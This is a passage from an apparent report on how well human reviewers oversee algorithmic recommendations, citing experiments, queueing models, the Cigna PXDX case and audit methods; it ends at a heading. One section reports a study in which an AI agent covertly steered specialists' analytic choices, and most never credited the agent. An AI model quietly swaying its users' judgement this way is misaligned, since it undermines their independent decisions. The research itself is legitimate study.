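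The professionals followed both programs fairly rarely, so this result does not mean that they approved whatever the program recommended. Advice also did not raise their earnings in the experiment, and the researchers therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. In signal detection terms, the professionals were reluctant to accept advice and could not tell which program's advice was worth following, so telling them to be more sceptical would address neither problem.

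Discrimination is particularly hard to detect one case at a time. If a bank's program recommends refusing a foreign applicant with an irregular income, the refusal may be reasonable. Detecting unfairness requires comparing the refusal with the program's recommendations for similar local applicants. A loan officer who handles one file at a time may never make that comparison, though an auditor with access to all the recommendations could make it in an afternoon.

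Removing the program would not have solved the problem, because the professionals' own biases affected their decisions when they worked without AI. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the program. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, these reviewers had the power to prevent discrimination but lacked some of the knowledge and perhaps some of the motivation.

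### Two readings of an early result

Two 2019 experiments by Green and Chen are among the most cited in this field, and later accounts of them conflict. In *Disparate Interactions*, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each one was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. One group also saw an algorithm's risk score.

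People who saw the score were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the score itself. As in the benefits office, the first comparison favours giving people the advice and the second counts against having them review it, and later accounts tend to cite only one of the two. Neither comparison supports the claim that seeing the score made people's predictions worse, though the second could be misread that way.

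Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and several ways of presenting the score. They set three requirements:

- people should be more accurate with the algorithm than without it
- they should be able to judge how accurate it is and rely on it accordingly
- they should use it without bias

Participants consistently met only the requirement of greater accuracy. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. In the original experiment, the scores also tended to raise participants' risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones. A program could therefore make an office's decisions more accurate even if staff applied its advice unequally to different groups.

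The participants were laypeople whose estimates had no consequences for anyone. The experiments are useful mainly as an early demonstration that people can benefit from advice without knowing when to trust it.

### Better diagnoses and fewer detected errors

Clinicians made substantial gains in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026). The 70 participants worked through written diagnostic cases, some with conventional reference sources and others with a version of ChatGPT configured to follow a set procedure. In the ChatGPT group, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. The AI's opinion came first in half of the AI-assisted workflow variants, and the clinician's came first in the other half.

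| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional sources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion first | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both AI-assisted groups did significantly better than the group with conventional sources. They did not differ significantly from each other or from the AI alone. The trial is therefore good evidence that the advice helped, but not that the clinicians improved on the AI. They might have scored higher on these cases by copying its answers. In a hospital, clinicians would still need to examine the patient and decide what to tell the AI, whereas the trial used written cases in which that information had already been gathered and selected.

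Access to a strong AI may not be enough to improve accuracy. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual sources and let them use it as they wished. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without access. It was clearly good enough to help, so the physicians who had access must have failed to obtain good advice from it, recognise that advice or use it.

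Everett and colleagues' procedure may have helped by making clinicians confront each disagreement. But the two trials used different participants, cases and versions of the AI, and no group in the later trial received the AI's answer without a summary comparing the clinician's view with the AI's. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to unrestricted access to the AI, its answer alone, or its answer with the summary.

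In a study published in *PNAS* in 2026, Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published papers' results from their data and code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and others let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance. According to the 2025 working paper, the teams without AI and those using ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced results about equally often, and the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the teams without AI.

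The success rate, which measured only whether teams reproduced the published numbers, showed no harm from AI assistance. But the teams without AI found on average 0.7 more major errors in the papers than the AI-assisted teams, and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams. One possible explanation is that people who had ChatGPT run or interpret the code spent less time reading it themselves.

These results apply to the versions of ChatGPT that the teams used. AI systems have since become much better at running and repairing code, so AI-led teams might now do far better. It is harder to predict whether assisted researchers would also notice more of the errors in a paper, because a better assistant gives them even less reason to read the code.

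### The average of 106 experiments

Individual experiments can be unrepresentative, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes from these results using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

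On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). Part of this shortfall may be statistical. When an experiment has few participants, the better of the two averages is often the one that benefited from luck, which makes the benchmark unfairly high.

The effect also depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's results where people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding people reduced the AI's performance where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). On average, combining the two reduced performance in decision tasks, such as classifying images or forecasting. Results were significantly better than this in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but there were too few of these tasks to establish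 a gain. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

As an illustration, Vaccaro and colleagues cite two tasks from work by Cabrera and others.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why only the bird-watchers improved on it. A rough calculation shows that they were better at settling disagreements with the AI. If people's mistakes were independent of the AI's, and people kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they would have disagreed with the AI on about 36% of pictures in the bird task. To reach 90% accuracy overall, they would have had to settle about 86% of those disagreements correctly. In the review task, they would have disagreed with the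 AI on about 48% of reviews and settled only about 60% of those disagreements correctly, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI.

People who know a subject well can often see why an answer is wrong. Someone who recognises a wren has a reason to reject the AI's claim that it is a sparrow, but someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for rejecting the AI's judgments. This is probably why people contributed most in the experiments where they were already more accurate than the AI, and it supports Green's doubts about asking staff to correct a program that outperforms them.

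### When close following helps

Suppose there are two possible decisions, and the algorithm is right in a share *p* of the cases where it disagrees with the reviewer. If she can't tell which of these recommendations are right and follows a share *s* of them, the share of disagreements that end correctly is:

- *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)

If the recommendations are correct in 80% of disagreements, following half of them settles 50% of disagreements correctly and following all of them settles 80%, so it is sensible to follow them closely. If they are correct in only 20%, following more of them reduces accuracy, and following all of them settles just 20% correctly. If they are correct in 50%, the result is 50% however many a person follows. People can therefore follow advice closely and become no more accurate, even if they make no avoidable mistakes, because the advice is no better than their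 own judgement where the two conflict. The weaker algorithm in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment was barely better than guessing, so it could hardly have helped anyone.

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, describes an extreme case of harmful advice. The researchers asked people six questions about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI almost always got them wrong. People working alone answered 27.5% correctly, and those with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly. The experiment measures the effect of wrong advice, not how often ordinary advice is wrong, so the threefold drop does not estimate the effect of using AI at work.

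Participants could also decline to answer. In the first version of the experiment, those without AI declined 36% of questions and those with AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. A caseworker who is unsure can normally ask for another document or refer the claim to a supervisor, so an office should watch for a similar drop in these requests and referrals. If referrals fall sharply after an office introduces a program, the recommendations may have resolved real uncertainties or hidden them. Planting errors in claims that usually need a referral would help to distinguish the two.

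The timing of advice can also affect how much harm it does when it is wrong. In two experiments on judging defendants, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. Everett and colleagues' clinicians scored slightly higher when the AI's opinion came first, although the difference was not significant. The two findings are compatible because anything that makes people follow advice more readily will help when the advice is mostly right and hurt when it is wrong. An office therefore can't choose the best order without knowing how accurate its program is.

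People often follow algorithmic advice too little, even when following it would make them more accurate. A researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy described a fact-checking experiment that tested whether this happens because people underrate the AI or because they overrate their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the difference between how participants used the AI and how an ideal statistician would have used it. Telling such people how accurate the AI is may not help much unless they also learn how accurate they are themselves. An office could show caseworkers their own results on reworked claims next to the program's results on the same claims.

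In the experiments where advice improved accuracy, the advice contained something people lacked, and people either accepted most of it or could recognise when it was wrong. Everett and colleagues' clinicians worked with an AI that scored 15 points higher than clinicians with conventional sources, while the bird-watchers knew enough to reject many of the AI's mistakes. The experiments without gains usually lacked one of these features. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information beyond the model's, the European professionals rejected too much of the advice to benefit, and Goh and colleagues' physicians made too little use of a very capable AI.

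Some decisions have no right answer, so experiments cannot measure whether advice makes them more accurate. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, participants had to choose between two defensible methods. The researchers randomly selected which method the agent would favour, without telling the participants, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

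Neither choice was a mistake, so following the agent closely did not make any single analysis less accurate. But if thousands of analysts use an agent with the same preference, their studies will tend to agree for a reason unrelated to the data, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. Similarly, software in a benefits office that always treated borderline couples as living together could settle a contested policy question without anyone deciding it.

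Participants also did not reliably report the agent's influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An office should therefore not rely on asking staff how much a program influences their judgement calls. It could take copies of closed claims on which senior officers disagree, randomly vary the recommendation shown to caseworkers, and count how often their decisions change with it.

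## Measuring how much reviewers can inspect

Most of these experiments gave participants a fixed set of cases and time to look at each one. A working office receives new recommendations every day, and even a caseworker who is good at spotting errors will miss those in files she has no time to open.

### The capacity condition

Let *V* be the number of recommendations that need review in a given period, *L* the time that one proper review takes, and *C* the reviewer time available. The office can review every recommendation properly only if:

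- *V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the condition fails, coverage is *C*/(*VL*). *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this condition to patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, and calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but each institution has to measure its own *L* and *C*.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a day, a proper review takes 12 minutes, and eight caseworkers each have six hours a day for reviews. Reviewing everything properly would take 200 hours, and the office has 48. Its caseworkers can review 240 claims properly (24% coverage) or spend just under three minutes on every claim. Full coverage with proper reviews would take 34 caseworkers.

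A manager who counts only corrections may not notice when coverage falls. In an office that handles 1,000 claims a day, with a tenth of the recommendations wrong, caseworkers might review 240 randomly chosen claims and correct 60% of the errors in them. They would correct about 14 errors a day and leave 86. If the number of claims doubled and the staff stayed the same, they would still correct about 14 but leave 186.

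Naito also calculates that if the total review work (*V* × *L*) grows by 30% a year and would otherwise soon exceed capacity, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years. Halving the time per review has the same effect. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before the shortfall.

These results matter most where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to produce. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But one month's increase doesn't establish a trend, and a benefits office's caseload depends mainly on how many people need benefits.

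### Timing a proper review

To find *L*, the office should first decide how accurate a proper review has to be. For instance, it might require caseworkers to correct at least 60% of wrong recommendations and override no more than 2% of right ones. It can then prepare files with known answers, some with planted errors, and give each file a randomly chosen time limit. *L* is the shortest limit at which caseworkers meet the standard. Timing caseworkers on ordinary files could underestimate *L*, because they may already be rushing.

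Researchers have to assign the time limits at random because reviewers spend longer on harder files. In ordinary work, the longest reviews could contain the most mistakes even if extra time helps.

The table gives invented results for the benefits office, assuming that caseworkers override 1.7% of correct recommendations at every time limit, that they choose claims to review at random, and that the office follows the program's recommendations on the rest.

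| Time limit | Correction rate | Claims checked a day | Correct decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10% | 960 | 895 |
| 6 minutes | 35% | 480 | 910 |
| 12 minutes | 60% | 240 | 911 |
| 24 minutes | 65% | 120 | 906 |

Only the two longer limits meet the standard, so a proper review takes 12 minutes. With three-minute reviews, the office could report that a person had looked at 96% of its claims, but it would make more mistakes than with no review, because caseworkers would correct about 10 errors and change about 14 correct recommendations to wrong ones.

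The office should use the average review time in the capacity condition, even though the median may describe a typical claim better. Suppose four-fifths of claims take five minutes and the rest, perhaps from self-employed people, take 40. The average is 12 minutes and the median is five. A manager who planned with the median would expect the staff to review 576 claims a day when they can review only 240.

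The time for a review should also include any work that follows from it. Naito divides reviewing into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and responding, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. A more accurate program may reduce the time spent judging but not the time spent responding. In the benefits office, a caseworker who approves a recommendation has finished, while one who overrides it may have to recalculate the award and write to the claimant.

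Contracted hours overstate *C*, since caseworkers also answer the phone, attend meetings and take leave. Tired people may need longer to reach the same standard, so the office should run some of its timed tests at the end of the day.

### Choosing which claims to check

An office with 24% coverage can choose its 240 claims at random or by a risk score that estimates how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. The score might be based on the program's confidence, the type of claim and the errors found in past appeals. Suppose the 240 claims with the highest scores contain 70 of the day's 100 errors. The table shows the results if Teams A and B keep their earlier correction rates of 30% and 60% on the claims they check.

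| Claims checked | Errors among them | Correct decisions, Team A | Correct decisions, Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 240 at random | 24 | 896 | 911 |
| 240 with the highest risk scores | 70 | 913 | 939 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 885 | 945 |

By using the score, Team B gains 39 correct decisions with eight caseworkers, compared with 45 with 34 caseworkers when it reviews everything. The score makes an even bigger difference to Team A, whose review does harm when it covers random claims or all claims but helps when it covers only risky ones. Team A is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and its review helps only if that ratio exceeds the number of right recommendations for every wrong one. That number is about 2.4 among the 240 riskiest claims but nine among all claims.

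The teams might not keep the same rates, though. Caseworkers may override more readily when they know a score flagged the claim, and the errors a score can find may be easier or harder to confirm than others. Risk-based selection also creates more work per check. Team B would make about 45 overrides a day instead of 18. If each override took an extra 20 minutes to write up, the additional 27 would take nine hours, enough time for 45 checks.

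Some checks should stay random even if the score works well. The caseworkers in this example never open the other 760 claims, which contain 30 errors. If a software update doubled those errors to 60, the checks on high-risk claims might show nothing unusual. The score could also miss the same errors as the program. If both use the same tax records, neither will flag a claim that the program has matched to the wrong person.

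High-risk claims also overstate the overall error rate. The recommendation is wrong for 29% of the 240 high-risk claims. A manager who applied that share to all 1,000 claims would expect 290 errors, but there are only 100.

People may also learn what raises the score. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) note that in fraud detection or content moderation, opponents who work out which cases receive little scrutiny can stay just below the threshold. They suggest making inspection partly random while still giving more attention to high-risk cases.

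If Team B used 40 of its 240 daily checks on random claims from outside the high-risk group, it would lose at most about six correct decisions a day. Over a month of 20 working days, the office would collect 800 of these claims, enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within 1.5 points. Senior officers would have to rework the claims to get that estimate, because caseworkers who catch 60% of errors would report a rate of about 3%.

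### Why a queue makes reviewers more selective

The discussion so far has assumed that review time does not depend on how busy the office is. Bartolucci and Vivo use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study how time spent on one case delays all the others. In their model, an AI-assisted task takes time to review, and more time if a missed error comes back as a complaint or correction. Reviewers miss fewer errors when they spend longer on each case, but each extra minute helps less than the one before.

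The average time that a task waits before anyone starts on it is:

- wait = λ × E[*T*²] / (2*C*(*C* − λ × E[*T*]))

Here λ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, *T* is the total human time a task takes, E[ ] is an average, and *C* is now the hours of work the team supplies per hour. As the incoming work approaches capacity, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and waits grow very long. Because the formula squares *T*, a few very long tasks also add a lot to everyone's wait.

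A program can therefore save time on the average task and still make the queue longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, doing a task by hand takes about an hour. With AI, every task needs a half-hour review, and 15% of tasks come back for rework that averages more than two hours. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but if one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because a team close to capacity benefits more from a lower average time per task.

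The model also gives a rule for deciding what to check. Suppose a reviewer glances at a recommendation and judges that it has a probability π of being wrong. Let *K* be the loss if an error escapes, κ the rate at which checking reduces the remaining risk, and θ the cost of the delay that an hour of her time imposes on everyone in the queue. When she starts checking, she reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ*K*π and adds delay at a cost of θ. Checking is worthwhile only if:

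- π > θ/(κ*K*)

Above this threshold, the best time to spend is (1/κ) × ln(κ*K*π/θ), where ln is the natural logarithm. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer should skip more recommendations and spend less time on those she still checks.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same number of tasks, but more high-risk ones in the second. Because risky tasks need longer reviews, the queue grows, and reviewers become less thorough even though there are more errors to find. The threshold for checking a recommendation rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. A recommendation with a 20% chance of being wrong is therefore no longer checked, and one with a 50% chance gets about a quarter as much time as before.

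The reviewer in the model weighs one claimant's risk of a wrong decision against the delay to everyone else. The result looks like automation bias, but she isn't deferring to the machine, and warning her about bias would leave her queue just as long. An office that finds a low correction rate should compare how often reviewers catch planted errors in busy and quiet weeks before it sends them for training. Appraisals that reward closing cases could have the same effect as a longer queue, because they give caseworkers another reason to avoid delay.

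The model is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo haven't fitted it to data from a real workplace. It assumes that the first minute of checking is the most productive. If a caseworker needs four minutes to open the payslips and find the right month, a two-minute check achieves almost nothing, and she would do better to skip some claims and check others fully.

Another difficulty is that an error lengthens the queue only if the case returns to the office. A claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal takes up no more of the office's time. An office that measures only its own hours will therefore underestimate the harm from missed errors, especially if few people appeal.

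### Evidence on time and effort

Some evidence from outside the model supports the idea that reviewers are less careful when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. Promotion may change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work. But promoted examiners are also more experienced, which should improve their decisions if it has any effect, so lack of time is a plausible explanation.

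Time pressure may also make people rely more on what they see first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rastogi and others which found that an AI's suggestion anchored people more strongly when they had less time.

AI can create this pressure by making material faster to produce than to check. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a comment article that draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, describes a "creator" who uses AI to write a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert who then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang estimate that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on such a document and now do more than 80%. They also say that overloaded reviewers sometimes have to let problems pass. These are anecdotes and rough estimates, but they describe an office where *V* has grown and *C* has not.

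Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort directly. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through a website for paid online studies, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the value was right. The researchers had written the values themselves and knew the right answers. Half the participants only had to mark wrong values, while the other half also had to type in the correct ones.

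Participants who had to supply the correct value marked fewer values as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer right values. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the result as reduced engagement, and it does show that even a little extra work discourages corrections. In signal detection terms, however, participants mainly became more reluctant to override, and they were no worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

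Whether that reluctance does harm depends on how often the program is wrong. Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy from the last seven tables, and the value was wrong in four of them. If the reluctance didn't lower participants' accuracy on those tables, it would raise accuracy in an office where 90% of recommendations are right, because it would prevent many more wrongful overrides than it would add missed errors. An office mainly worried about wrongful refusals might still object, because some of the missed errors would be refusals.

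Typing one number is also much less work than writing a report to justify an override, so the experiment gives little evidence of how strongly a long form would discourage caseworkers. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each value is right and another correct the wrong ones. In the benefits office, this would stop caseworkers from approving a claim to avoid the paperwork. But they would probably also flag more correct recommendations, which the second group would need time to handle.

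Participants did about equally well whether the first three values were all correct or all incorrect, and whether or not they could earn a bonus for accuracy. But among those who had answered a survey a week earlier, people with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values.

Participants averaged 55 seconds on both correct and incorrect decisions, and their total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but rejected more correct values. Participants chose their own pace, so the experiment can't establish what would happen if an employer gave them more or less time.

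Reviewers seem to need knowledge more than time to catch some errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. If a benefits office finds that caseworkers miss a type of error at every time limit, it should look at their training or the evidence in the file before hiring more caseworkers.

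### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The best-known figure for a short review comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX. The software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna doesn't consider medically necessary. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusal to pay. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

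Former employees said the doctors approved these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed the refusals.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said PXDX was simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm. It said the system applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it checked claims after treatment, and that these refusals made up less than 1% of Cigna's claims. In a longer statement, Cigna Healthcare added that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, that medical directors reviewed those whose codes didn't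 match, and that a physician could resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. Cigna didn't give a different figure for the time doctors spent in either statement.

Much of Cigna's reply concerns how many people the system affected and how badly. If Cigna is right, the 1.2 seconds applies only to a small share of its claims, most of them for modest sums. The question about the doctors is the same even if the software is called code-matching, because a computer still proposed a refusal and a person had to approve it.

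The capacity condition limits how many refusals the doctors can have properly reviewed in the reported time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the doctors can have properly reviewed at most 600 of them, or 0.2%, even if they spent no time on the rest. The number of refusals alone leads to a similar conclusion. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, according to Cigna's scorecard. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

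These limits hold only if the records cover all the time people spent reviewing. In another organisation, a nurse might have read each file beforehand, or the software might log only the final screen. Former employees' accounts make such unrecorded time unlikely at Cigna, but an evaluator elsewhere would need to rule it out.

A short review time makes it very unlikely that the doctors improved the decisions, because they could hardly have noticed when the software was wrong. The decisions may still have been right. If a rule is sound and the codes are correct, refusing a claim in one second gives the same answer as refusing it in ten minutes.

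The software made at least one mistake. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, and one of its doctors upheld the refusal on appeal. An independent reviewer then found that the test was justified and had confirmed a deficiency. One case can't show how common such mistakes were. Appeals would reveal few of them, since Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal.

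A long review time doesn't prove that the review was good either. A caseworker may leave a file open while she answers the phone, and Beck and colleagues' participants spent as long on their wrong decisions as on their right ones. Review times are most useful for showing that reviewers had too little time to review properly. An office still needs planted errors or reworked files to find out whether reviewers who had enough time did so.

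In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over PXDX to go ahead. Courthouse News reported that he considered Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't settle what the doctors did. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of 3 million people.

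### The 90% reversal figure

Accounts of automated insurance refusals often quote a 90% reversal or error rate alongside the 1.2 seconds. The 90% figure comes from a lawsuit against a different insurer, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care elderly patients need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal, and describes this as the program's error rate. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and says that it appears to relate to data for the whole market.

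Even if the figure is correct, a reversal rate among people who appeal is not an error rate for everyone. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the relevant kind of plan. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of these insurers' refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, that is about 120 appeals and at least 96 reversals. Nobody has checked the 880 refusals that patients didn't appeal, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be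 anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

According to a later ProPublica report, the chair of a congressional committee wrote that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise care in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't cover PXDX, which checks bills after treatment, though she suggested they might be illustrative of it.

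A random sample would give a much better answer than any of these figures. If independent doctors reviewed a random 400 of the 300,000 PXDX refusals, they could estimate the share that was wrong to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours, less time than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent refusing all 300,000.

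## Measuring oversight in systems already in use

Reporters had to rely on internal documents and former employees' accounts to find out how Cigna's doctors worked. An organisation that wants to measure its own oversight can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance what to record about each case.

### What to record

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as the reviewer saw it, with the input data and software version | Finding overrides, and recalculating the recommendation if the data were wrong |
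| Her judgement before she saw it, for a random sample of cases | Finding out whether she changed her mind |
| The documents she opened | Identifying decisions she made without the evidence |
| The time she spent on the file | Identifying reviews that were too short |
| The final decision and who made it | Comparing it with the recommendation and the right answer |
| Her reason | Finding out what she knew that the program didn't |
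| Later events, such as appeals and corrections | Helping to establish the right answer |

The office should save the recommendation and the data as they stood when the caseworker decided. If the tax office corrects a claimant's income in June, an auditor who opens the live file in July will see only the new figure. A caseworker who sensibly followed the evidence in May will then appear to have ignored it.

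Written reasons are useful mainly because they give auditors something to check. If a caseworker writes that the payslips contradict the tax record, an auditor can compare the two and check whether she opened the payslips. The office should also ask caseworkers to explain a random sample of approvals, so that approving isn't always the easier option.

A caseworker who never opened the payslips can't have checked them, but one who opened them may not have read them. If managers use a log of opened documents to appraise staff, caseworkers will probably learn to open every document whether or not they need it.

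### What an office can infer from its records

Evaluators can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by their override rates, and frequent agreement with a program doesn't prove that reviewers defer to it. The EDPS describes Durham police's use of HART, a program that estimated suspects' risk of reoffending, as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed it, though they might have reached many of the same conclusions by themselves. To measure the program's influence, an evaluator needs to know how often officers would have reached the same conclusion without seeing its recommendation.

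If senior officers rework a sample of claims blind, the sample must include approvals, because that is where the missed errors are. Suppose Team A decides 10,000 claims, of which it overrides 750, and the office reworks 100 overrides and 100 approvals. At the team's usual rates, about 60 of the overrides and eight of the approvals will be wrong. An auditor who pooled the samples would report an error rate of 34% instead of the real 11.5%, because overrides make up half of the pooled sample but only 7.5% of the claims. She has to weight each sample's error rate by the number of claims it represents.

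Second reviews can also mislead when the senior officer has less information than the caseworker, who may have spoken to the claimant. And the review isn't blind if the caseworker's notes mention the recommendation.

The office can count appeals at no extra cost, but appeals, like the insurers' reversal figures, don't give an error rate for all claims. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the caseworker made a mistake, since the claimant may have produced a document the caseworker had never seen. Appeals are most useful for discovering types of error. If three claimants win because the program used the tax record of someone with the same name, the office has reason to search all its files for the same error.

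An office with several branches can introduce a program in some of them first. If errors fall from 18% to 14% in those branches and from 18% to 16% in the others, the program probably accounts for two of the four points. This comparison is most reliable if the office picks the first branches at random. If enthusiastic managers volunteer, their branches might have improved anyway.

Much of the research on risk scores in criminal justice has this weakness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews AI in judicial decisions. The largest body of evidence it covers on the tools' effects is a combined analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review also cites evidence from Virginia that a sentencing tool's influence on judges declined over time.

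Randomly withholding recommendations on some cases avoids the problem of volunteers and compares decisions from the same period. It is also possible where the law requires a human decision, because a person decides every case either way. But even in a randomised trial, the outcome needed to judge a decision may never happen. This difficulty affects bail, lending and many other decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

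When a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

Counting only visible outcomes rewards excessive caution. Suppose one judge releases 200 of 1,000 people and ten of them miss their court date, while another releases 800 of 1,000 and 120 miss it. The first judge's failure rate is 5% and the second's is 15%, but the first may have jailed hundreds of people who would have appeared in court.

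One shortcut is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same age, charge and criminal record. This fails if judges respond to something the data leave out. A judge might jail a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and released men with similar records would then be a poor guide to how he would have behaved if released.

A better method is possible when courts assign cases to judges at random. If one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 60% of a comparable group, the lenient judge's results indicate how the additional 20% behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others that used this method to compare judges with a machine-learning algorithm. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The method gives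 no direct evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the researchers had to test several assumptions about them.

Judges may also have aims that the data don't capture. A sentence can be meant to punish as well as to prevent crime, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Bail is easier to study because the law allowed the judges Kleinberg and colleagues studied to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

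### The trial in Dane County

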